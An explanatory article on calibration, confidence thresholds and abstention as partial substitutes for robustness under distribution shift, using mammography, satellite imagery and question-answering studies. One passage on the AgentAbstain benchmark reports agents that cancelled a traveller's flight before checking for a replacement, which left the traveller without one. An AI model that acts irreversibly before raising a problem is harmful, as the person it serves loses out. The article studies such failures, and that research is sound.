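# Uncertainty estimates and abstention as substitutes for robustness under distribution shift

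## The case for a system that knows when it is out of its depth

Distribution shift, a common cause of failure in machine-learning systems, is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Developers train a system on examples, each an input paired with the correct output (its label), and then test it on further examples from the same source. A good test result is a fair guide to later performance only while later inputs resemble those examples. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Many researchers try to build systems that stay accurate on OOD inputs. Others have proposed a seemingly easier alternative, a system that estimates how likely it is to be wrong and declines to answer when the estimate is high.

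### What changes between two hospitals

IAIA-BL is a breast-cancer classifier trained on 516 images of breast masses from Duke University's hospitals. Given the part of a mammogram that contains a mass, it first classifies the mass's edge, or margin, as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated, and then uses the margin scores to predict whether the mass is malignant. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) ran the same network on images from Emory University. They measured its margin classification by AUC, the chance that a mass of a given type receives a higher score for that type than a mass of another type does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The average AUC fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory, where the AUC for indistinct margins was 0.50. The Emory test set had only 103 images, so the 95%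 interval around 0.63 runs from 0.51 to 0.75, but even the top of that range is far below the Duke figure. Two other networks trained on the same data dropped by similar amounts.

The hospitals differed in several ways, which are different kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but P(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x, stays the same. GE machines produced about 80% of the Duke test images, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines and had already been processed by proprietary software. Emory's patients were also younger. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat scanner differences and patient differences as separate kinds of shift, because a new scanner changes how the anatomy appears in the image, while a new population changes the anatomy itself.

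Class frequencies can change too. At Duke, 36 of the 78 test images showed a malignant mass, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory. Suppose some appearance is twice as common among malignant masses as among benign ones. By Bayes' rule, a mass with that appearance has a 63% chance of being malignant in the Duke set and a 42% chance in the Emory set, so an output of 63% would be right at Duke but too high at Emory. *Calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, is especially sensitive to such differences in prevalence, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. If developers know the new frequencies, they can correct the problem fairly easily by reweighting the training examples to match.

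A harder case is semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, so every answer the network can give is wrong. Radiologists' standard vocabulary has five margin types, and IAIA-BL was trained on three. Moffett and colleagues kept the other two out of their Emory test set, but a hospital that used the classifier on every mass would not exclude them.

Finally, in concept shift, the labelling rule itself, P(y|x), changes. One radiologist labelled all the Duke images, whereas several labelled Emory's during routine screening, and radiologists disagree moderately often about margins. The same image can therefore have one correct label at Duke and another at Emory. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this unless someone knows how the rule changed. Concept shift is also hard to detect, because the images need not look unusual. Moffett and colleagues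 think such disagreement played a significant part in the fall from 0.95 to 0.63, though they could not say how much of the fall each change caused.

### From robustness to abstention

Robustness means continuing to give correct outputs under distribution shift. IAIA-BL did not have it, at least for margins. The alternative starts from a confidence score, which is any number a system yields that ought to be higher when its answer is more likely to be right. In a classifier this is often the probability it assigns to its top class. Abstention means declining to give an answer or take an action. Selective prediction joins the two: the system answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is then the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. For a prediction f(x), a score s(x) and a threshold t:

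coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y | s(x) ≥ t)

A classifier that answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 of the 600 wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. On familiar data, giving up some coverage can greatly improve accuracy. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained a small language model to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings. It made at least one mistake in 34.3% of test sentences. Among the 40% of sentences on which it was most confident, the figure was below 2%.

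A system that acts autonomously needs to recognize when distribution shift has put it out of its depth, because testing can cover only the situations that testers think of. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel scenarios in the real world, and that some mistakes there, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash, are irreversible. If systems keep failing on novel inputs, people can trust them to act alone only to a limited extent, however good their average performance.

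Proponents of abstention argue that a system need not handle every novel input correctly if it can recognise the ones it would get wrong, and then stop or hand the case over. Engineers have long relied on devices that fail safely, such as electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) puts the "reject option", in which a classifier makes no prediction when its confidence is low, in the same category. A person typically examines the rejected case instead.

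A few months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, gave the idea its best-known form. Under its definition, a model performs reasonably on a new distribution if it often performs well and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. One suggested experiment drops the demand for good performance almost entirely. The goal is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, even where its transcriptions are poor.

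Much of the reply's appeal rests on the idea that recognising failure is easier than avoiding it. The same agenda contains an argument for this in its discussion of estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data. A network needs to have learned what unfamiliar images show to label them correctly, but it may need much less to estimate its own error rate on a batch of them. If the new data look nothing like the old and accurate prediction is hopeless, the correct estimate is a high error rate.

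OpenAI's researchers hold a version of this view today. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In the accompanying post of the same name, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models "can abstain when uncertain". Abstention is the only correct response to an unanswerable question, and no amount of robustness would improve on it.

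In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call it "fundamentally flawed" to detect unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. A network trained to separate cats from dogs has had no reason to learn what separates either from an aeroplane, and it may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. On this account, the apparent difference in difficulty between noticing an unfamiliar input and labelling it is partly an illusion, because the same training left the network unable to do either. The objection applies to one popular family of methods, so it does not by itself rule out other ways of getting a warning.

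### Five premises

Researchers commonly keep the two properties apart. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, list withstanding hazards and identifying hazards as separate problems, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has one set of scores for robustness and another for "predictability", which includes whether an agent's confidence tracks its success. That separation leaves open whether one property can stand in for the other. For abstention to replace robustness, five things have to hold:

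1. Signal: a confidence score falls on the inputs where the system would err.
2. Threshold: a cut-off chosen before the shift keeps its promised error rate after it.
3. Action: the system does abstain when the score is low.
4. Coverage: the system still answers enough inputs.
5. Fallback: something safe and competent takes over the rest.

The signal premise is about error, which is different from novelty. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference with two chest X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the networks' internal representations only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. In six trials, a monitor on the outputs never raised an alarm, while a monitor on the internal representations raised one every time because it had detected a real but harmless change.

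Harm without an alarm is the more dangerous case. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* the warning concerns classifiers that take closeness to the decision boundary, the line where one class gives way to another, as their sign of doubt. That works where training examples are dense. Where they are sparse, distance from the boundary means very little, so a strange input can land far from the line and get a high score. IAIA-BL offers a related caution. Its developers designed it so that a doctor could check which part of the image it relied on, and at Emory almost all of its strong activation fell inside the region that radiologists had marked, slightly more than at Duke. By that measure nothing had gone wrong. (Emory's radiologists drew looser boxes, which may explain the increase.)

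A score can also remain useful after a shift even when its threshold no longer keeps the error rate as low as expected. Zheng and colleagues moved their model from company filings to financial news, where 58.8% of sentences contained an error. Abstention reduced the error rate, but only to between 15% and 25%, even at low coverage. An operator who had set the threshold on filings, expecting errors below 2%, could not have foreseen this from the filings alone.

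For a simple classifier, the action premise holds automatically, because a line of code compares the score with the threshold. It is less certain for agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, because the model itself usually has to decide to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a sound task and a version with one change, such as a missing parameter or a conflict between two records, that makes it wrong to proceed. A model earns credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or queries the flawed one. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random cannot beat 25%. The best model scored 59.5%, and skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at the tasks.

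The benchmark records only behaviour, so some of these failures may occur because the model lacked a warning signal rather than because it ignored one. In others, the model reports the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, some models cancelled first and reported a problem only after finding no suitable replacement, which left the traveller without a flight. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) documents a similar weakness by withholding information that agents need. Agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask for help. But in the same work, reinforcement learning on well-judged questions made a 32-billion-parameter model better both at asking and at finishing tasks.

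Coverage matters because a system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. When Zheng and colleagues tried their model on general social-media posts, it made at least one error on about 95% of them, so even a perfect confidence score could have accepted only about 5% of the posts without letting errors through. None of the actual scores identified a usefully large error-free subset.

Abstention also depends on whoever or whatever receives the declined cases. A blown fuse leaves a circuit in a safe state, but an aircraft can't safely switch off in mid-flight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that asking a person is difficult when an emergency leaves no time, or when a task is so complicated that it may be unclear what to ask. The person can also be wrong. At Emory, the declined cases would have gone to radiologists, who disagree with one another about the same margins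 that the classifier got wrong.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

Abstention might replace robustness as a way of preventing harm from wrong answers, but it does not supply right ones. A classifier that declines to read a mammogram cannot misread it, but the patient still needs a reading, which a robust classifier would have provided.

They also depend on different premises. For abstention to prevent harm, the signal, threshold and action premises must hold and the fallback must at least be safe, but coverage can be tiny. For abstention to supply right answers, the system also needs either good coverage or a fallback that can do the task, and in the second case the competence comes from outside the system. A hospital with enough radiologists may be content to rely on them, since it loses only some of the labour it hoped to save. The arrangement is much less attractive if the system was meant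 to work in places, or at speeds, that people cannot manage.

The original worry was about systems acting alone. Using abstention to prevent harm means accepting that the system will not act alone on unfamiliar inputs. *HiL-Bench* states this tradeoff openly: its goal for agents is "selective escalation" instead of full autonomy. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their social-media results that abstention complements training data from the right domain but "cannot substitute for" it. They are using "substitute" in the more demanding sense, since a model that declined every post would have made no errors but extracted no names.

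## Calibration and how it degrades under shift

The signal premise requires only that a confidence score be lower where the system errs. Operators usually also want the score to match the system's accuracy. If 90% confidence reliably means nine right answers in ten, a hospital can decide in advance which cases a classifier may handle alone. Developers can achieve this match fairly easily on familiar data, but they often lose it under distribution shift.

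### Measuring calibration

Let ŷ be the class that a classifier predicts, y the correct class and s the confidence score, expressed as a probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(ŷ = y | s = p) = p

The probability on the left runs over inputs and labels drawn from some distribution, which matters a good deal later. Nobody can check the equation exactly, because few predictions in a finite test set share the same score. Researchers therefore sort the n predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin B they compare the share of right answers, acc(B), with the mean confidence, conf(B). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions |B| in each bin:

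ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60% | 110 | 55% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10% | 3.0% |
| High | 500 | 95% | 450 | 90% | 5% | 2.5% |

The ECE is 6.5%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the ECE equals mean confidence (83.5%) minus overall accuracy (77%).

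ECE has a blind spot. A classifier with the same answers that attached 77% confidence to every one of them would have an ECE of zero, yet its score would be no help in choosing which cases to decline. The Brier score does register the difference. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. If the example has two classes and every prediction has its bin's mean confidence, a right answer at 95% adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 2 × 0.95² = 1.805. The average over all 1,000 predictions is 0.325. A constant confidence of 77% would give a worse score, 0.354, despite its perfect ECE. However, the Brier score mixes calibration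 with accuracy, so under shift it rises partly because the answers get worse.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks of the 2010s were mostly overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller network of an older design. They traced the problem to the training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce this average by becoming more confident. The extra confidence carries over to new images, on which the network still makes mistakes.

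Their remedy, temperature scaling, has become the standard first correction. It works as follows:

1. Train the network and then leave it alone. For each class k it produces a raw number zₖ, called a logit.
2. Divide every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, and convert the results to probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
3. On labelled examples held out from training, find the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood.
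4. Use that T for every later input.

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't reorder the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The procedure cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on the 110-layer network, and from 5.5% to 1.9% on a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single number was enough because the networks' overconfidence followed a simple pattern.

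Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling assumes the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature of 2 suits the logits 4, 2 and 0 if predictions with those logits are right 67% of the time. If images from another source produce the same logits but the top class is right only 40% of the time, the temperature should be about 10. The procedure can't detect this change because, with the temperature fixed, the same logits always produce the same confidence.

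### What happens as the shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google tested calibration under shift on a large scale. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising records, then progressively altered the test data. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities, producing 80 altered versions of each test set. They also rotated and displaced handwritten digits. They trained the text classifier on ten newsgroup topics, then tested it on posts about ten others and on sentences from an unrelated collection. The advertising model predicted clicks from Criteo's dataset of 37 million records, in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

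The researchers compared an uncorrected network with temperature scaling, dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic variational inference. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, ten in this case, each trained from different random starting weights. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over draws from it. The last three methods rely on disagreement, because networks that fit the training data equally well may differ on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence. The researchers also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they vary only the last layer.

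Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives the ECE of the main methods across the altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median, upper quartile | ImageNet: median, upper quartile | Advertising: median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.7%, 28.8% | 10.2%, 16.4% | 9.7%, 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9%, 18.0% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 11.3%, 14.9% |
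| Dropout | 3.4%, 17.4% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7%, 11.0% | 3.2%, 5.3% | 10.0%, 14.1% |
| Variational inference | 6.4%, 18.7% | not run | 25.4%, 25.4% |

Temperature scaling worked well when the shift was small. On CIFAR-10 it kept the median calibration error below 5%, but the error rose to 18% or more under harsher distortions. On the advertising data it did worse than no correction. Good calibration on the ordinary test set usually did not predict good calibration after the shift.

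Deep ensembles held up best overall. They had the lowest upper quartile on both image collections, and on text they were the only method whose uncertainty consistently rose on unfamiliar topics. Networks with twice as many filters calibrated no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Five members gave most of the benefit but required five times the computation of one network. On the advertising data, though, dropout had the lower ECE, while ensembles had the better Brier score over most of the range. Variational inference did best on the handwritten digits but was very hard to train at large scale.

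Even the ensembles got much worse under shift. On CIFAR-10, their ECE rose from 3.1% at the lower quartile of the altered test sets to 11.0% at the upper quartile, and their Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.572. A harder test used DNA sequences from ten bacterial classes that the classifiers had learned and 60 that they had not. Ensembles were again the best method, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

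Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, object that artificial corruptions are a poor guide to healthcare, where a shift may mean new kinds of patients or a changed protocol. The objection is fair, and a later study partly addressed it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain. Ensembles were again better calibrated than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers combined them with.

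### Newer and larger models

The networks in the 2019 test are now old. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the newest image classifiers at that time were among the best calibrated and that shift harmed their calibration less. The improvement was clearest in designs without convolutions (the small sliding filters that earlier networks relied on), such as the vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large networks first trained on broad data, had clearly better calibration under shift than classifiers trained from scratch.

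Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple improvement to temperature scaling. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the examples used to fit the temperature, in a ratio of about one to ten. Calibration under shift improved, even for medical images, probably because the textures lower the fitted confidence everywhere. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. Adding textures tended to harm ensembles, which are less overconfident to begin with.

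Some recent networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the ordinary images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. The newer networks were underconfident, and their ECE fell as the distortions grew stronger. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original procedure, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

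Calibration can improve under distortion even when confidence does not respond to the added errors. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence on ordinary images was about 77%. Its accuracy could then drop by nine points with no change in confidence, and its calibration would look perfect because the drop would cancel the underconfidence. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images to 1.6%, but then nothing offsets a drop in accuracy. For EVA at the two highest intensities of distortion, ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. The improvement also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions and distorted those. Calibration error again rose along with classification error. They attribute the ImageNet result to extensive training on similar images,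 not to the networks' design.

The best recent figures come from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. *M-PFT* (2026) presents a method for keeping such models calibrated during tuning for a task, and tests it on four shifted versions of ImageNet: new photographs, sketches, artworks, and natural images that tend to fool classifiers. The average ECE was 3.9% for the untuned model, 3.0% after ordinary tuning and 2.0% with the new method. For comparison, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an average of 4.4% for an untuned model on ten ordinary collections, with 1.6% on photographs of common objects and 9.1% on satellite images. These figures suggest that such a model is about as well calibrated on sketches and paintings as on photographs, but the web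 is full of sketches and paintings, so they may not be unfamiliar to a model trained on web images. The satellite figure suggests that calibration may be worse on images less like the training data.

Calibration can degrade severely when clouds obscure satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image networks, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and trained a small classifier on top of each. On clear images the networks averaged about 84% accuracy with an ECE below 4%. When the researchers added synthetic cloud at five levels, mean accuracy fell to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, where the networks' ECE ranged from 32% to 82%. Cloud covers the whole scene at the fifth level, so low accuracy is expected. A calibrated classifier would have very low confidence on such images, but nearly all of these were overconfident.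 Simulated sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and motion blur did much less.

Clear-weather tests also gave almost no help in choosing a network. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by ECE on clear images and again at the third level of cloud. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. A temperature fitted on 400 clear images did not restore calibration under cloud, and neither did ensembles. However, these ensembles were weaker than the ones in the 2019 test because their five members shared one frozen network and differed only in the small classifier on top. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

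When cloud covered the scene, the networks pretrained on satellite pictures became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Their internal representations changed less, and their confidence hardly responded to the changes that did occur. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize, from correlational evidence, that pretraining had rewarded features that stay constant under disturbance. If so, an attempt to make the networks robust suppressed the drop in confidence that would have signaled errors, without preventing the errors.

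Researchers are still improving calibration corrections fitted only on familiar data. *TrustMix* (2026) reports the lowest or joint-lowest ECE on the most severe distortions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It leads less consistently on negative log-likelihood, where some rival methods beat it.

### A property of a model and a distribution

Calibration is defined over a distribution, so the same network can be calibrated on one set of inputs and miscalibrated on another. All these methods face this problem, and better engineering can reduce it but not remove it. A classifier's accuracy on the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence is an average over easier and harder inputs. Suppose two thirds of these inputs are sharp images, on which it is right 90% of the time, and one third are blurred images, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is then 80%, which matches its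 confidence. If a new hospital sends one sharp image for every two blurred ones, the average drops to 70% and the classifier is overconfident, even though neither the classifier nor its accuracy on each kind of image has changed.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turn this into an exact condition for covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. A score means the same thing before and after the shift if and only if, among the inputs that receive it, the mean true probability of each class is the same in the old data and the new. They find this encouraging because the inputs can change drastically without changing these averages. In the example, calibration would not change under any shift that kept the ratio of sharp to blurred images the same at each level of confidence.

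The condition is less helpful before the developer has seen the new data. To guarantee calibration under every possible covariate shift, the developer has to allow for one in which the same kind of input keeps appearing. The score would then have to equal the true chance of being right on that input. Since the input could be anything, the score would have to be correct for each input separately, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

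Staying calibrated under shift is a weaker requirement than robustness, because a model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if it reports a suitably low confidence, such as 30%. But it requires accurate knowledge about unfamiliar inputs, which the system already lacked. And if the labelling rule changes, as it did between the radiologists at Duke and Emory, even a model whose scores were correct for every image under the old rule will be miscalibrated under the new one. Passing a calibration test therefore shows that a model is calibrated only for the distribution the test data came from.

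### Correcting a known shift

Operators are not always in the dark, however. A hospital that replaces its scanner knows that it has done so and can collect images from the new machine. If the shift is covariate, it can reuse its old labelled examples by giving each one a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The more common a kind of input has become, the larger its weight. Weighted averages over the old data then equal ordinary averages over the new data. In the example, each old sharp image gets a weight of 1/2 and each old blurred image a weight of 2, which lowers the estimated accuracy at 80% confidence to the correct 70%. The hospital can also fit a temperature without new labels, by minimising the weighted negative log-likelihood.

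Reweighting needs a representative sample of the new inputs, a good estimate of the ratio w(x), and labels that still follow the old rule. The old data must also contain every kind of input found in the new data, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Inputs that are rare in the old data are nearly as much of a problem. If one old image in 1,000 is blurred and half the new ones are, each old blurred image gets a weight of 500. In a held-out set of 1,000 old images with one blurred image, that image would carry half the total weight, and a mistake in its label could ruin the estimate. Dong and colleagues note that reweighting is often criticized for being unstable when the ratios are large.

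Their own method avoids the ratio by training the classifier to satisfy their condition directly, matching the averages in the old and new data at each confidence level. It must therefore estimate the true class probabilities for the new inputs, which have no labels. The estimate comes from a second output layer on the same network, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons the first layer does.

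Reweighting thus suits shifts that are mild, slow or announced in advance. An operator who can label new cases can refit the temperature instead, which is simpler; Lehmann and colleagues did so with only 400 labelled images. Either correction comes only after a batch of new inputs has arrived, so the first unusual mammogram from a new scanner still gets its confidence from the old calibration.

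## Answering only when confident enough

A system that abstains needs a rule for when to answer. The standard rule compares the loss from a wrong answer with the loss from giving none. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this approach to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. In a hospital, d might be the price of a radiologist's time relative to the harm of a misreading. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs d. Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

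1 − p ≤ d, that is, when p ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the system should answer whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being right. At 90%, the expected loss from answering is 0.1, half the loss from abstaining. At 70%, it is 0.3, so the system should abstain. The rule picks the action with the lower expected loss for each input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss. If there are only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so answering is always better than abstaining once d exceeds 0.5.

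A system can follow the rule without knowing p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The system needs to know only whether p is above 0.8. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Under distribution shift, the estimates are usually wrong. If a classifier reports 90% confidence on images where it is right 60% of the time, and d is 0.2, it will answer them all at an average loss of 0.4, twice the loss from declining.

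Penalties for errors and abstentions can also be hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot. They prefer to let the operator set a tolerable error rate, then look for the confidence threshold that lets the model answer the most inputs within that rate.

### The risk-coverage curve

To see what each threshold would achieve, researchers sort the test inputs from most to least confident and calculate the error rate among the first ten, the first twenty and so on. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, put 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, which stated a confidence with each answer. These are four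 points on its curve:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The first increase in the threshold barely helps, while the second cuts errors per answer by more than half but also reduces coverage by a third. The last row is based on 52 answers, one of them wrong, so the true risk there could easily be several times higher.

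The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat line at the overall error rate. A perfect score places every right answer ahead of every wrong one, so the risk stays at zero until the right answers run out. For a system with overall accuracy a, the area then has its smallest possible value:

smallest area = (1 − a) + a ln a

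At Gemini's 76.4% accuracy, the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.03 if the confidence score ranks answers perfectly and 0.24 if the score is useless. Because both limits depend on accuracy, a system with excellent ranking and poor accuracy can have a larger, and therefore worse, area than one with poor ranking and excellent accuracy. The area also weights all levels of coverage equally, including those an operator would never choose.

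### Ranking and calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. How well that order places right answers above wrong ones is called ranking quality, and it is separate from calibration. Suppose a classifier gets six of ten cases right, and gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its mean confidence is 97.4% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is badly calibrated. Yet a threshold of 97% accepts all six right answers and no wrong ones. The classifier in the previous section that gave every answer 77% confidence was perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would accept either all its answers or none.

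*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this second problem. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether it could solve a maths problem before attempting it. One version predicted success on 82.4% of problems and solved 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, fewer than if it had predicted success every time. A version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its predictions right.

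An operator who can choose a threshold on labelled examples like those the system will receive needs only confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Correcting the calibration may not help. With two classes, for example, temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Calibration matters more when inputs come from several sources, because the same score may then correspond to different probabilities of being correct.

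### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Kamath, Jia and Liang were the first to study this problem in language processing, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to find the answer to a question within a passage. The training data came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The model answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of questions in five other collections, which included news stories, trivia and web searches. Each test was half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of the other collections.

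When the model gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on questions from other sources. Because its calibration differed between sources, ranking a mixture of questions by its probability could place an unfamiliar question above a familiar one that the model was much more likely to get right. When all the test questions came from one source, the model's own probability worked about as well as the researchers' more elaborate score.

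That score came from a second model, called a calibrator, which predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the first model's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other collections, then tested it on a collection that neither model had seen.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
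|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than two thirds of the improvement in coverage at 80% accuracy came from using a calibrator, and the rest came from training it on some unfamiliar questions. Using the same unfamiliar questions to train the answering model instead gave a coverage of only 51.8%. Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs reduced its coverage to 51.7%. Passages differ greatly in length between collections, so the calibrator may have partly learned to recognise the source. The calibrator helped least on questions that require combining several facts, which none of the other collections resembled.

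These figures measure only how well confidence ranks the answers, because each coverage uses the threshold that worked best on the test questions. An operator could not have known that threshold beforehand.

### A ceiling on coverage

The bottom row of the table follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a system would be right on a share a of all inputs if it answered everything. If it answers a share c of them with selective risk r, its right answers make up (1 − r) × c of all inputs. That cannot be more than a, so

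c ≤ a / (1 − r)

The model averaged 59.9% accuracy on the mixed tests, and dividing by 0.8 gives the 74.9% in the table. With a permitted risk of 5%, coverage cannot exceed 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%, when a = 0.60, and about 5% when a = 0.05.

Only a more accurate system can raise this ceiling, because abstention just selects among the answers the system already gives, however good the confidence score is. If a shift cuts accuracy from 60% to 30%, the ceiling at 5% risk also halves, from 63% to 32%. The coverage premise therefore requires some robustness, and it requires more when the operator wants a larger share of inputs answered.

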